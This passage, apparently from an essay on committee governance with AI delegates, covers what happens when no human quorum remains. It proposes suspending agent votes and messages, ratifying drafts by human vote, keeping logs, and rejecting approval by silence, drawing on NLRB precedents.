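Many of the other decisions did not need to be redone. In one run of 20 cases on the NLRB's list, 15 are marked as closed and five as having a new decision. The board had to do similar work after the Supreme Court invalidated three appointments in 2014, and it issued 103 new decisions within a year. The NLRB's *Information on Decisions Issued by January 4, 2012 Board Member Appointees* defines a closed case as one that the original decision ended, for instance because the parties settled or complied. A new decision means that a panel reviewed the record and decided the case again, which directors should also do when they ratify.

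Liebman said that she and Schaumber had settled the disputes they agreed on (NLRB, 2010). The panels that redid the cases could start from the work of two experienced people, a Democrat and a Republican. After an all-agent session, people have to do that work for the first time. There could also be far more of it, since agents might produce 600 decisions in a night. Reconsidering them at ten minutes each would take 100 hours.

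### If the last person drops off at minute 20

Suppose the nine-member committee has a human quorum of three and opens a meeting with three people and four delegates. Two of the people leave at minute 12. The chair keeps discussing the lease with the delegates until her connection fails at minute 20.

The committee lost its power to decide at minute 12, eight minutes before the all-agent session began. Whatever it approved before then stands. A written procedure for the rest might look like this:

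| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Minute 20 | The meeting software finds no person connected. It suspends the meeting, blocks votes, payments and outgoing messages, and alerts the three people who had attended |
| Minute 30 | If fewer than three people are back, the software closes the meeting and marks everything produced after minute 12 as a draft |
| Within an hour | The secretary tells all nine members what the committee decided, what is only a draft and when they will vote on it |
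| Within seven days | At least three people meet and vote on the lease itself. If they do not, the draft lapses |
| Afterwards | The secretary keeps the logs until the time for challenges has passed |

The software should act before the secretary does, because a message to the landlord could turn a harmless draft into a legal dispute. If the block fails and the delegates approve the lease at minute 26, that vote is also part of the draft, and the secretary should promptly tell the landlord that the committee has not approved anything.

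The ten-minute wait follows the American Institute of Parliamentarians' advice that a chair should not adjourn too quickly. Its opinion suggests considering why people are missing, such as bad weather, and letting those present call others. When no humans are present, the software has to call them.

A week is a reasonable default for the vote, but the landlord's offer may expire sooner. The committee could authorise a named member beforehand to handle urgent matters when it has no quorum. The NLRB's regional directors have a comparable role. They may certify union elections while the board lacks a quorum, as the board confirmed in its first published decision after regaining one in 2026, according to LRI Online's *The ‘New’ NLRB’s First Published Decision* (2026).

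The logs should show when each person connected and left, what instructions each delegate had, which model it ran on and how it voted. Article 58 is a useful guide for the minutes. It requires them to list who attended and how each director voted, and the chair and secretary must sign them within seven days. Such records can matter years later. In 2026, judges were still considering the House's proxy votes from December 2022.

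Full transcripts are riskier to keep. beSpacific's *All Those A.I. Note Takers?* (2026), a digest of a New York Times report, warns that opponents in a lawsuit may be able to obtain every word, and that sharing a meeting with an AI bot may end the confidentiality of legal advice. The committee could keep attendance and voting records for years, but transcripts only until the 120 days or any similar period runs out. Once someone threatens a challenge, it should delete nothing. It should discuss legal advice with no AI delegates present.

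### Approval by silence

The seven-day vote is the step busy members will most want to skip. They might prefer a rule that makes the draft final after a week unless somebody objects. Under that rule, a draft can pass without anyone having read it, and the minutes will not show whether anyone did.

Suppose each of the nine members has the same chance of reading the draft, they act independently, and nobody who reads it objects. A positive vote needs at least three readers, all of whom vote:

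| Chance that each member reads it | Silence: passes with no readers | Positive vote: enough people take part |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39% | 5% |
| 25% | 8% | 40% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 91% |

If each member has a 25 percent chance of reading a draft, the positive vote fails 60 percent of the time because too few people vote. The silence rule approves those same drafts, although at most two people have read them. Members are equally inattentive under both rules, but only the positive vote makes this visible. However, a committee whose members rarely read anything could hardly act under the positive vote.

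The NLRB uses a form of approval by silence. When it regained its quorum in January 2026, its staff adopted judges' rulings almost automatically once the time to appeal had run out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal Labor Board Gets Back in Action With Routine Decisions* (2026). But a judge had already decided each of those cases, the losing side had a strong reason to object, and the board had told its staff to do this. No judge has reviewed a draft from an all-agent session, and a member with no stake in the lease has little reason to open the email.

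Under Delaware's ratification law, a failure to object matters only after the directors have adopted a resolution with a proper quorum. A 120-day period then runs, after which most challenges are too late. The deadline does not bind anyone who was entitled to notice but never received it.

A committee could safely treat silence as approval where people have already voted on the terms. For example, it could decide at a proper meeting that its agents may reorder office supplies for up to $500 a month unless a member objects within three days. The members would have set the limit themselves, and a bad order would cost little to reverse. The office lease would still need members to vote in favor.
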